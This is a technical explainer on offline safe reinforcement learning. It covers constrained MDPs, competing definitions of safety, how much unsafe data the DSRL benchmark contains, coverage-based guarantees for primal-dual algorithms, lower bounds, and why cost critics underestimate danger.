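# Can a policy learned offline from data containing unsafe trajectories be guaranteed safe?

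## What does it mean to learn a safe policy from a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical score. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a driving program, the car's speed and the distance to whatever is ahead), takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over a whole run, usually by trial and error, in which the agent tries actions, including bad ones, and learns from the results. A bad trial does no harm in a simulator, but it can injure someone on a road or a factory floor. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives this risk as the reason to train offline, from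 a log of past behaviour and with no trials.

Offline safe reinforcement learning aims to learn a policy that earns a high reward and stays within a safety limit, using only a fixed log of past runs. The log typically includes unsafe runs. Researchers have proved several guarantees for policies learned this way, but each holds only under certain conditions. In practice, it matters which of those conditions someone with only the log could check.

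### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$, a distribution $\rho_0$ of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The cost is a second number at each step, zero when all is well and above zero when the agent breaks a safety rule. A cost limit $\kappa$ caps the total. One recorded run from start to end, with its states, actions, rewards and costs, is a trajectory, $\tau$. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

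$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\kappa .$$

In words: among all policies whose average total cost stays within $\kappa$, find the one with the highest average total reward.

A discounted cost limit gives little weight to late violations. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007, so a policy can meet the limit and still break rules freely late in a long run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sum the costs of each run without discounting. Their collection, DSRL, is the field's main test bed. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, state the expected-cost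 problem with a discount but run their experiments on DSRL. The discounted cost in a theorem and the total cost measured on the benchmark are different quantities, though both are called "cost".

### What the learner may not do

The learner receives a dataset of steps, each with a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced those steps. It may be one driver or a mixture of many drivers and programs, and usually nobody has a description of it. The learner can reuse the dataset any number of times, but it cannot try an action to see what happens, return to an interesting state, or run a partly trained policy to measure its cost.

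With a fixed dataset, any improvement on the logged behaviour depends on a guess about what would have happened under different choices. If the dataset has no example of an action in a given state, its consequence there is unknown, and the learner cannot test its prediction by trying the action, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the problem to distributional shift, which occurs because the learner trains on the states and actions of one policy but is deployed on those of another. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes the shift worse, because it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. An out-of-distribution action, one unlike anything the dataset records in that state, can then lead to states where the estimates are even less accurate, so that errors compound, as *From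 Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

A common remedy is to add the constraint $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon$, which keeps the learned policy $\pi$ close to the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ and so close to the data. This constraint does not make $\pi$ safe on its own, because $\pi_\beta$ satisfies it with distance zero and still produced the unsafe trajectories.

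Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the offline setting is attractive because training poses no risk when the agent never interacts with the real environment. The risk instead arises at deployment, since without a simulator the finished policy gets its first real test when it first runs in the world.

### Three promises under one word

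Papers on this subject use "safe" in at least three senses. The most common is the limit on average cost in the formula above, $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa$, where $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of a run. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's cost exceeds $\kappa$: $\Pr[C(\tau)>\kappa]\le\delta$ for some small $\delta$. A stricter variant limits the probability that the run enters an unsafe state even once. An every-step constraint permits no violations: $\Pr[c(s_t,a_t)=0]=1$ for every $t$.

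The differences are large. Take a limit of 10, a $\delta$ of 0.5%, and three invented policies:

| Policy | Average cost at most 10? | Over 10 in at most 0.5% of runs? | No violation at any step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 100 in 1% of runs, otherwise 0 | Yes (average 1) | No (1%) | No |
| Cost 9 in every run | Yes (average 9) | Yes (never over) | No |
| Cost 5,000 in 0.4% of runs, otherwise 0 | No (average 20) | Yes (0.4%) | No |

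The top row shows that a policy can meet the cost limit and still be unsafe in some runs. One run in a hundred has a cost of ten times the limit, but the policy's average cost is only a tenth of the limit. The bottom row shows that a chance constraint can't replace a limit on the average, because it ignores how bad the rare failures are.

Limiting the average cost does put some bound on the bad runs. By Markov's inequality, if the average cost is at most 10, then at most 10% of runs can cost 100 or more. The bound is much weaker for costs just above the limit, since up to 91% of runs could cost 11. Wachi and colleagues give a tighter bound for the case where cost counts the steps spent in unsafe states. The probability of at least one violation is then no larger than the expected number of violations, so an average-cost limit of 0.01 guarantees that a 1% chance constraint is met. But this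 limit is overcautious. It rules out the policy in the top row, which violates in exactly 1% of runs, because its average cost is a hundred times the limit if each violating step costs 1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* for robots that must avoid collisions. A suitable cost function can make the average-cost limit imply the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent.

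Most offline work aims for safety only on average. Five of the six offline algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list constrain expected cumulative cost. Keswani and colleagues object that such a limit does not explicitly address violations at individual states, and their work is part of a newer line that aims for safety at every step. The choice of definition also determines which recorded trajectories count as unsafe. Under a cost limit, a trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the limit, while under an every-step rule it is unsafe if it contains any violation. Every trajectory of the cost-9 policy is therefore safe under the cost limit but unsafe under the every-step rule.

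### A car nearing an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The dataset contains many drives that reach the same state, 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Some drivers braked and stopped 5 metres short of the obstacle. Others continued, and a second later they were 10 metres away and still travelling at 20 metres per second.

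At that moment the car has touched nothing and the cost is zero, but full braking from there still ends in a collision at about 15 metres per second. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulate a similar emergency-braking task in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Late in the run, their controller tries to avoid a violation, but its state and the limits of its brakes already make one unavoidable. Such a state is safe but infeasible, meaning that it violates no constraint now but every policy will violate one later.

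The log therefore records a cost of zero at the step with the fatal decision, and the cost appears only later, when no decision could have helped. A learner that used only the cost recorded beside each action would not learn that "continue" is unsafe. A policy that faithfully imitates the log is also unsafe, because if 30% of the drivers continued, it will continue and crash on about 30% of its own passes.

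### What the DSRL datasets contain

DSRL covers 38 tasks in three simulators. Twenty-one come from Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots steer around hazards or run under a speed limit, and eight come from Bullet Safety Gym, which has similar tasks with shorter episodes. The other nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive, where collisions, leaving the road and speeding incur costs.

Liu and colleagues included unsafe runs in the DSRL datasets on purpose. For the robot tasks, they trained agents with several online safe-learning algorithms and gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training, so the data includes runs made under both strict and loose limits. They also kept the policies fairly random to add variety. For MetaDrive, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model. They then used a density filter to remove some runs wherever many had nearly the same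 total cost and reward. They wanted a wide range of trade-offs between reward and cost so that an algorithm could be tested at several cost limits. The share of unsafe runs in a DSRL dataset therefore reflects this curation, not how often any one robot or driver behaved unsafely.

Costs and rewards vary widely in these datasets. The highest cost of any run is 40 in the dataset for CarRun (a Bullet Safety Gym task) and 400 in the one for CarCircle2 (Safety Gymnasium), while the benchmark's cost limits lie between 10 and 80. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) tabulate the rewards in *DexDICE*, and those for the simulated half-cheetah range from about 6 to 2,807. They also count the safe runs in every dataset at one limit per task (20, 40 or 80). The safe share ranges from 19% in PointCircle1, where a robot earns reward for circling and incurs cost for straying out of bounds, to 87% in one of the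 MetaDrive datasets. In total, 32,430 of 76,093 runs are safe, or 43%, so most of the benchmark's data is unsafe at those limits. The safe share depends on the limit. CarRun is 72% safe at a limit of 20 and entirely safe at 40, because none of its runs has a higher cost.

In many tasks, the unsafe runs are also the ones with high rewards. For each task, Seo and colleagues count a run as high-reward if its reward exceeds the 90th percentile among safe runs. In PointCircle1, 793 of the 1,098 runs are high-reward, and only 3% of those are safe. Liu and colleagues describe such high-reward, high-cost runs as tempting for an offline learner. High reward is less closely associated with unsafe behavior in tasks where the starting position is random. In PointGoal1, a navigation task, 44% of the high-reward runs are safe. Luck probably accounts for part of that, since Liu and colleagues explain that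 the robot in Goal tasks sometimes starts with a clear path to its target.

### Shares and coverage

A dataset's *safety mix* consists of the shares of safe and unsafe trajectories and the states and actions that each kind covers. The shares alone describe a dataset poorly. Suppose two driving logs are each half safe. In the first, the safe half consists of drivers who met an obstacle and braked 30 metres away from it. In the second, the safe half drove on empty roads, and everyone who met an obstacle drove into it. Only the first log contains evidence that braking works. In the second, braking 30 metres from an obstacle is an out-of-distribution action, and deleting the unsafe half would leave a log with no obstacles in it.

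Coverage is the extent to which the data contains the states and actions that a particular policy would visit. Theorists measure it with the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

A policy can exceed the cost limit even when every run in its training data stayed within it. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) took DSRL datasets, kept only the runs within the limit, and trained policies by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict the recorded action in each state. With a limit of 25, the cloned policies averaged a cost of 32.9 on PointButton2 and 44.2 on PointCircle2.

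### The two learned parts

To treat "continue" as dangerous, a method has to carry the later crash back to the earlier decision. The usual device is a *cost critic*, a learned function that predicts the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

Thirty metres from the obstacle, the log records zero cost for both "brake" and "continue". An accurate cost critic for a policy that brakes in time still assigns a high value to "continue" and zero to "brake".

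The other learned part is the policy that acts on these predictions. In much recent work it is a generative policy, which samples actions from a learned model of the data. Koirala and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both use a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns random noise and the current state into an action resembling the recorded ones. Keswani and colleagues name the representation of the safety constraint and the extraction of a policy from it as the two principal design choices in the field. (Their own critic predicts the worst future violation, where Koirala and colleagues' predicts summed cost.)

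An error in either the critic or the policy can make the car unsafe. If the critic underestimates the danger of "continue", a policy that follows it perfectly will drive into the obstacle. If the critic is exact but the policy samples "continue" one time in twenty, the car crashes on one pass in twenty. A guarantee based on both parts therefore needs a bound on the critic's error and another on how far the sampled actions stray from the ones the critic rates as safe.

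## How much safe data does a proof of near-safety need?

The guarantees in the theorems on this question depend on individual steps rather than whole trajectories, specifically on how often the log contains the states and actions of the highest-reward policy that stays within the cost limit. A log may therefore contain all of these steps without containing a single safe trajectory, and it may contain hardly any of them even if 90% of its trajectories are safe.

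### Policies as frequencies

The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ is the frequency with which it visits each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Suppose someone picks a random step from a run, choosing step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Then $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is the chance that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at that step. The policy's expected discounted cost, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is simply $\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. This sum is linear in $\mu^\pi$, and so is the corresponding sum for reward. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, therefore start from the constrained problem as a linear program:

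$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\bar\kappa,$$

$$\sum_{a}\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

Here $\bar\kappa=(1-\gamma)\kappa$, so a cost limit of 10 with $\gamma=0.99$ becomes $\bar\kappa=0.1$. (Ko and colleagues instead require a second reward to stay above a threshold. With costs between 0 and 1, setting that reward to $1-c$ gives the version above.) The last line requires the frequency of being in a state to equal the frequency of starting there plus the frequency of arriving from elsewhere. Any $\mu$ that satisfies it is produced by some policy, and dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers that policy.

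A learner with only a log doesn't know $P$, so it can't solve this program directly, but it can estimate the sums by reweighting the recorded steps. If the log's steps come from a distribution $\mu_D$, each recorded step gets the weight $w(s,a)=\mu(s,a)/\mu_D(s,a)$. The largest such weight for a policy $\pi$ is its concentrability coefficient, $C^\pi$. When a policy takes some action 20 times as often as it appears in the log, each recorded instance is multiplied by 20, along with its noise.

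### Why candidate policies need coverage too

The usual way to handle the limit is to put a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on cost and look for a saddle point of

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(\kappa-J_c(\pi)\big),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected discounted reward and cost. Training pushes the policy to make $L$ large and the price to make it small. A policy over the limit drives the price up, and a policy under the limit lets it fall to zero. At a saddle point neither change helps any more, and with an exact $L$ and no restriction on the policies, the policy there solves the constrained problem.

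*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) gives an algorithm that runs this procedure on estimates from the log. In each round, the algorithm fits a reward critic and a cost critic to the current policy and separately estimates that policy's total cost. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the algorithm sets the penalty per unit of cost to its maximum, and otherwise to zero. It then shifts the policy towards actions with a high estimated reward after subtracting the penalty for their estimated cost. The output is a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds, so the agent picks one of them at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

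Their main theorem covers a log of at least

$$n\ \gtrsim\ \frac{C_{\ell_2}^2\,\log(\cdot)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varphi^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

steps. With high probability, the output then exceeds the limit by no more than order $\epsilon$ and earns within order $\epsilon$ of the best policy that meets the limit. Halving the error takes four times the data. The logarithm grows with the number of candidate functions and policies, $\varphi$ is a safety margin that some policy must achieve, and $C_{\ell_2}$ is a milder, averaged version of the concentrability coefficient, whose square never exceeds the maximum ratio.

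The theorem bounds the mixture's average cost, but the policies in the mixture can have very different costs. If one policy in ten has a cost of 100 on every run and the other nine have none, the mixture averages 10, which meets a limit of 10. An engineer who draws one policy from this mixture and installs it permanently has a 10% chance of getting the one with ten times the permitted cost.

The bigger requirement is in $C_{\ell_2}$, which must hold for every policy in the candidate class, a condition called *full coverage*. *Partial coverage* requires only that the log cover one good policy. Hong and colleagues trace their need for full coverage to the price update. To set the price in each round, the algorithm must determine whether its current policy is over the limit, so it must estimate that policy's cost. Their algorithm starts from the uniform policy. In the example of the car 30 metres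 from an obstacle, that policy brakes or continues at random, and estimating its cost requires data on what happens when the car continues. A log of careful drivers contains no such data, so a perfectly safe log fails full coverage unless the candidate class excludes every reckless policy from the start.

### Covering only the target

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) removed the stronger requirement for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features. PDOCRL, the algorithm of Ko and colleagues, removes it for general function classes. It updates the Lagrange multiplier using the cost of the reweighted log, $\frac1n\sum_j w(s_j,a_j)\,c(s_j,a_j)$, instead of the current policy's cost. Because this is an average over recorded steps, with every weight capped at a constant $C^*$, the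 algorithm can estimate it from the log whatever the current policy would do. The policy is a separate variable, and a critic $Q$ penalises any mismatch between the policy and the weights.

The theorem has the following conditions, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limit, which here also serves as the target.

| Condition | What it says | Can someone with only the log check it? |
|---|---|---|
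| Independent steps | State-action pairs are independent draws from $\mu_D$, and next states follow $P$ | Usually false as stated, since neighbouring steps of a run are related |
| Partial coverage | $C^{\pi^*}\le C^*$, with $C^*$ known | No, apart from a partial remedy in small finite problems |
| Safety margin (Slater's condition) | Some policy has normalised cost at most $\bar\kappa-\varphi$, with $\varphi>0$ known | Sometimes, if one identifiable driver in the log is well under the limit |
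| Policy class | $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$ | No |
| Value class | For every $\pi$ in $\Pi$, the class $\mathcal Q$ contains $Q_r^\pi$ and $Q_r^\pi+(1+\frac1\varphi)Q_g^\pi$, for $g=r$ and $g=1-c$ | No |
| Ratio class | $\mathcal W$ contains the true weights $\mu^{\pi^*}/\mu_D$ | No |
| Bounded classes | Weights are at most $C^*$, and values at most $(2+\frac1\varphi)/(1-\gamma)$ in size | Yes, by construction |

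The reward and cost functions are also known, the starting state is fixed, and the algorithm runs for enough rounds with optimisation routines whose average regret vanishes. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the output's normalised reward is at least that of $\pi^*$ minus $\varepsilon_n$, and its normalised cost is at most $\bar\kappa+\varepsilon_n$, where

$$\varepsilon_n=O\!\left(C^*\Big(\frac1\varphi+\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(|\mathcal W||\Pi||\mathcal Q|/\delta\big)}{n}}\right)$$

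for a single constraint. Solving for $n$ gives a data need that grows as $(C^*)^2/\epsilon^2$.

The theorem gives a rate with an unstated constant, so nobody can use it to calculate a safe policy's cost from a particular dataset. Setting the constant to 1 shows the scale. Take $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 10, a policy that achieves a cost of 5 ($\varphi=0.05$), $C^*=2$ and a logarithm of 30, which is small for neural networks. Guaranteeing a discounted cost of at most 11 then requires about 17 billion steps of data. DSRL's 76,093 runs, even at 1,000 steps each, total 76 million steps. Real problems probably need far less data than this worst case, but the theorem can't show that for any particular dataset.

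### What the safety mix does to the bound

Suppose a share $p$ of the recorded steps comes from the target policy and the rest from anything else, however dangerous. Then

$$\mu_D=p\,\mu^{\pi^*}+(1-p)\,\mu^{\text{other}}\ \ge\ p\,\mu^{\pi^*},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C^{\pi^*}\le\frac1p .$$

If a fraction $p$ of the data follows the target, the coefficient is at most $1/p$, which is 2 when $p$ is 50%, 20 at 5%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. It equals $1/p$ if the target takes some action that never appears in the other data, and is smaller if the other data overlaps with the target everywhere.

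The amount of extra data needed to offset dilution depends on the theorem. PDOCRL's bound grows with the square of the coefficient. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) prove a bound that grows only in proportion to the coefficient, for problems with finitely many states and actions. The table compares the two bounds, with the value for the 50% log set to 1.

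| Share from the target | Coefficient at most | Total steps needed (squared) | Target steps among them | Total steps needed (proportional) | Target steps among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 500 | 1 |

Under the proportional bound, the required number of target steps is the same in every row. Once a log has enough of them, adding a large amount of unsafe data takes more computing time but doesn't weaken the guarantee, whereas it does under the squared bound. In both cases, the unsafe data lowers the share of target steps in the log, but the proof remains valid if its other conditions still hold. These results concern worst-case bounds, and experiments on mostly unsafe data are separate evidence.

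The share $p$ is also different from the share of safe trajectories. Suppose 90% of the drivers in a log drive at walking pace and never hit anything. Their trajectories are safe, but the best policy within the limit drives faster, and the log contains almost no information about it.

A safe policy can also have a small coefficient when none of the logged runs is safe. For example, suppose a robot passes hazard A and then hazard B. In half the logged runs it steers around A and drives through B, and in the other half it drives through A and steers around B. Every run contains a violation, so the safe share is zero under an every-step rule. But at each hazard, the robot steers around in half the runs. If driving through a hazard doesn't change the state in which the robot reaches the next one, the coefficient of a policy that avoids both is 2, the same as if half the runs had been safe from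 start to end.

### Aiming below the limit

Both main theorems allow a small excess over the limit. The obvious fix is to train against a stricter limit, so that the stricter limit plus the excess does not exceed the real one. With PDOCRL's bound, this means replacing $\bar\kappa$ with $\bar\kappa-\varepsilon_n$.

Guaranteeing that the policy fully meets the cost limit sacrifices some reward, and the margin $\varphi$ determines how much. Consider an agent that follows $\pi^*$ in most runs and a more cautious policy, with cost at most $\bar\kappa-\varphi$, in a fraction $a$ of them. Its average cost is at most $\bar\kappa-a\varphi$. If $\varphi=0.05$, leaving room for an error of 0.01 requires $a=0.2$, which could forfeit up to a fifth of the maximum reward. Chen and colleagues find a loss of the same order, equal to the amount by which the limit is tightened divided by the margin. Coverage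 of one policy may also no longer be enough, because the comparison now includes the cautious policy. Hong and Tewari assume coverage of two policies when they guarantee exact satisfaction of the limit. Hong and colleagues, who already assume full coverage, obtain exact satisfaction at the same $1/\epsilon^2$ rate by tightening the limit and raising the upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier.

The "exact" guarantee still applies to the average cost, and it holds only with high probability over the draw of the log. The right amount of tightening also depends on constants that the theorems don't specify.

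Without a margin, no algorithm can guarantee exact satisfaction of the limit from a finite log. Chen and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem without a margin in which the expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{SC/((1-\gamma)^3N)}$ (up to a cap), where $S$ bounds the number of states, $C$ bounds the coefficient, and $N$ is the number of samples. This bound shrinks as the log grows but never reaches zero. Hong and colleagues call the margin condition mild, because anyone who knows that the problem has a solution can create a margin by loosening the limit slightly. The guarantee then covers only the looser limit, which is not enough if the original came from a regulator or a collision distance.

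### The coefficient and the function classes

Computing the coefficient of $\pi^*$ requires $\pi^*$ itself, the policy the learner is looking for, and the transition rule, to find out which states $\pi^*$ visits. PDOCRL takes an upper bound on the coefficient as an input, so the user has to guess one. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, a guess below the true coefficient excludes the best policy from the search, and their guarantee then allows a safety violation as large as the resulting loss of reward.

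They do have a remedy for finite problems. The algorithm starts with a small guess, solves the problem, and checks whether the resulting frequencies nearly satisfy the conservation law and whether the policy is safe. If a check fails, it doubles the guess. It stops when two successive guesses both pass and the larger one brings almost no extra reward. With high probability this happens before the guess exceeds four times the true coefficient. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the coefficient in advance, but the coefficient must still be finite, so the log's distribution has to include every state-action pair that the best policy visits. The checks also rely on counts of how often each state-action pair occurs, which is hopeless when states are camera images and no state occurs twice. (The same work relaxes the independence condition to allow one long run, at the cost of a factor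 that grows with the square of the time the run takes to forget its starting point.)

For large state spaces, the guarantee depends more on the function classes. PDOCRL's value class must contain the correct value function of every candidate policy, and its ratio class must contain the true weights of the best policy. A practitioner who picks a neural network architecture is assuming that both conditions hold, at least nearly. A bigger network makes them more likely to hold but increases the logarithm in the bound.

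Ko and colleagues use a five-state example to show why it isn't enough for the classes to contain the optimal solution. From the start, action L leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Action R leads to a junction, where L leads to a state that gives 2 per step forever and R leads to one that gives nothing. With $\gamma=1/2$, going left immediately and going right then left are both worth 1. A bad policy goes right both times and gets zero reward. Under the optimal value function, its first move still ties for best, because that function gives the value of acting optimally afterwards. The optimal frequencies put no weight on the junction, so the bad second move doesn't affect the calculation. The result is a saddle point whose policy gets no reward. Adding the bad policy's own value function to the class removes the problem, because that function gives the policy's true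 value of zero. Every policy in the example meets the constraint, so the failure only reduces reward. But the safety half of PDOCRL's proof relies on the same all-policy condition.

### Turning weights back into a policy

COptiDICE, a 2022 algorithm and standard baseline, also learns weights on the recorded steps. It then derives a policy by behaviour cloning, with more emphasis on recorded actions with large weights. Ko and colleagues prove that this cloning can fail on a finite log even when the weights are good.

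Their example has two states and two actions, and each of the four state-action pairs makes up a quarter of the log on average. The choice of action matters in only one state, where only action 1 earns a reward. Of the two candidate policies, the good one always takes action 1 in that state, and the bad one takes it only one time in seven. With the learned weights, exact extraction using the true data distribution gives an optimal policy, and weighted cloning on infinite data would also choose the good candidate. On a finite log of $n$ steps, cloning picks the bad candidate whenever one particular pair from the irrelevant state appears more often than the rewarded pair. The two pairs are equally likely, so this happens with probability at least 1/4 for every $n$. If the wrong action in the state that matters is a safety violation, the bad policy commits it in six out of seven visits to that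 state.

The example is artificial because the weights change with $n$ so that the good policy's advantage shrinks as fast as $1/n$, and because the class has only two policies. If the class contained all policies, cloning would choose the right action in the important state, since the wrong action there has zero weight. The proposition shows that good weights don't guarantee a good policy, but not that COptiDICE fails for this reason in practice.

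The benchmark results fit the suspicion. On eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks from DSRL, Ko and colleagues found an average normalised cost (measured cost divided by the limit) of 2.55 for COptiDICE, 0.30 for PDOCRL, and 1.96 for a variant of PDOCRL with a separate extraction step. PDOCRL's average was below 1 on every task, but it was 0.86 ± 0.82 on BallRun and 0.84 ± 1.01 on DroneRun. If the ± figures are standard deviations, some results on those two tasks must have been over the limit, because values between 0 and 1 can't have standard deviations that large.

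PDOCRL's rewards are harder to reconcile with a theorem about near-optimality. Its normalised reward averaged 0.30, against 0.52 for plain cloning of the safe runs, which also stayed within the limit on average, with a normalised cost of 0.82. On AntRun, PDOCRL scored 0.03, while CDT, a transformer-based method, scored 0.72. The earlier primal-dual-critic algorithm also has a theorem, but in Hong and colleagues' own tests it exceeded the limit on four of five tasks, with normalised costs from 2.29 to 3.53. The programs in these tests replace the theorems' exact searches with gradient steps on neural networks, and the data almost certainly lack full coverage of all the policies that a network can represent. A generative policy would add sampling error.

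### What no algorithm can do

Some of these conditions might be artefacts of the proofs. Lower bounds show which ones a better algorithm could not remove.

For finite problems, Chen and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed must grow at least in proportion to the concentrability coefficient and to $1/\epsilon^2$. They construct problems in which the best policy spreads thinly over many rarely recorded actions, some worth taking and some not, and a short log has too little data to distinguish them. Any algorithm then either loses reward or violates the constraints substantially. No algorithm can therefore improve in general on the proportional columns in the dilution table. Safety alone requires less data. Someone who already knows a safe policy, such as leaving the car parked, needs no data to stay safe and needs the log only to earn nearly the best reward as well.

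The harsher result concerns large state spaces. Dylan Foster and colleagues (2021) showed that good coverage and a correct value class do not guarantee that a few samples suffice. In their problems, the log covers every policy with a coefficient of at most 16, there are two actions, and the value class has just two functions, which include the value function of every policy. Choosing between two candidates takes few samples in ordinary statistics, but here any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, falls short of the best reward by a constant fraction of the maximum on some problem. If a state consists of 300 on-off sensor readings, there are $2^{300}$ possible states, and the bound is about $10^{30}$ samples.

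The culprit is what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The log includes states that no policy can reach, and the learner can't separate them from the reachable ones, so they create false correlations. One might object that a real log never contains unreachable states. A second theorem answers this with data from a mixture of actual policies, in which many recorded states are reachable only at certain times. The data need is then at least of order

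$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\},$$

where $C$ is the bound on the coefficient. An algorithm might escape the dependence on the number of states, but only by accepting exponential growth in the coefficient or in the effective length of a run.

These results are about reward, but they also apply to the constrained problem, because it becomes the ordinary one when the limit is so loose that every policy meets it. They rule out any general guarantee that assumes only coverage and a correct value class and needs a manageable amount of data however many states there are. The primal-dual-critic algorithm and PDOCRL don't contradict them because both also assume that the ratio class contains the best policy's true weights. The conclusion that unsafe data merely dilutes the log depends on that assumption too. Without it, irrelevant data can make learning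 infeasible instead of just slower. Foster and colleagues add that their construction extends to policy evaluation, so even estimating the future cost of one fixed policy from a log can take an infeasible amount of data.

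## How is future cost estimated from logged data, and where do the estimates fail?

Estimating a policy's future cost from a log may be infeasible in the worst case, but most practical methods do it anyway, by training a neural network as a cost critic. For each recorded step, with state $s$, action $a$, cost $c$ and next state $s'$, the program computes a target and moves the critic's prediction towards it:

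$$Q_c(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

The Bellman target adds the cost recorded at this step to the discounted prediction of future cost from the next state, assuming that the policy $\pi$ picks the next action. Training an estimator on its own predictions for later states is called bootstrapping.

In this example, the car is again 30 metres from the obstacle, a crash has a cost of 10, and future costs are not discounted. If the driver continues, that step has no cost, and the car is 10 metres away a second later. The next recorded step contains the crash, so the critic first learns a cost of 10 for continuing at 10 metres. On a later pass through the data, the target for continuing at 30 metres becomes 0 + 10. The estimated cost moves back one step at a time until it reaches the decision that caused the crash.

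The estimate can fail because the next action, $a'$, comes from the policy and not from the log. Suppose the half-trained policy would shift the car into reverse at 10 metres, which no recorded driver did. No recorded step corrects the critic's value for that action, so the network outputs whatever its weights produce, perhaps 0. The target for continuing at 30 metres is then 0 + 0, and the critic learns that the fatal decision has zero cost. The training loss doesn't reveal the error, because the prediction for every recorded step matches its target.

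### Choosing the lowest predicted cost

An action can have the lowest predicted cost because it is safe or because its estimate is far too low. A policy that looks for low predicted costs therefore tends to select underestimates. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, express this as an inequality for errors $\epsilon$ that average zero:

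$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_c(s',a')+\epsilon_{a'}\big)\Big]\ \le\ \min_{a'}Q_c(s',a').$$

For example, suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 1.9. Bootstrapping accumulates this bias across steps. If the minimum is too low by $b$ at every step, the total bias approaches $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of just 0.1 per step grows to 9.9, which would nearly cancel a crash cost of 10.

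Reward critics have the opposite bias, but it does less damage. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that errors in a reward critic are harmless as long as it still ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic's estimates must also be accurate in value, because the program compares them with a limit. If a critic underestimates every cost by 5, it still ranks the actions correctly, but an action with a true cost of 14 is estimated at 9 and passes a limit of 10.

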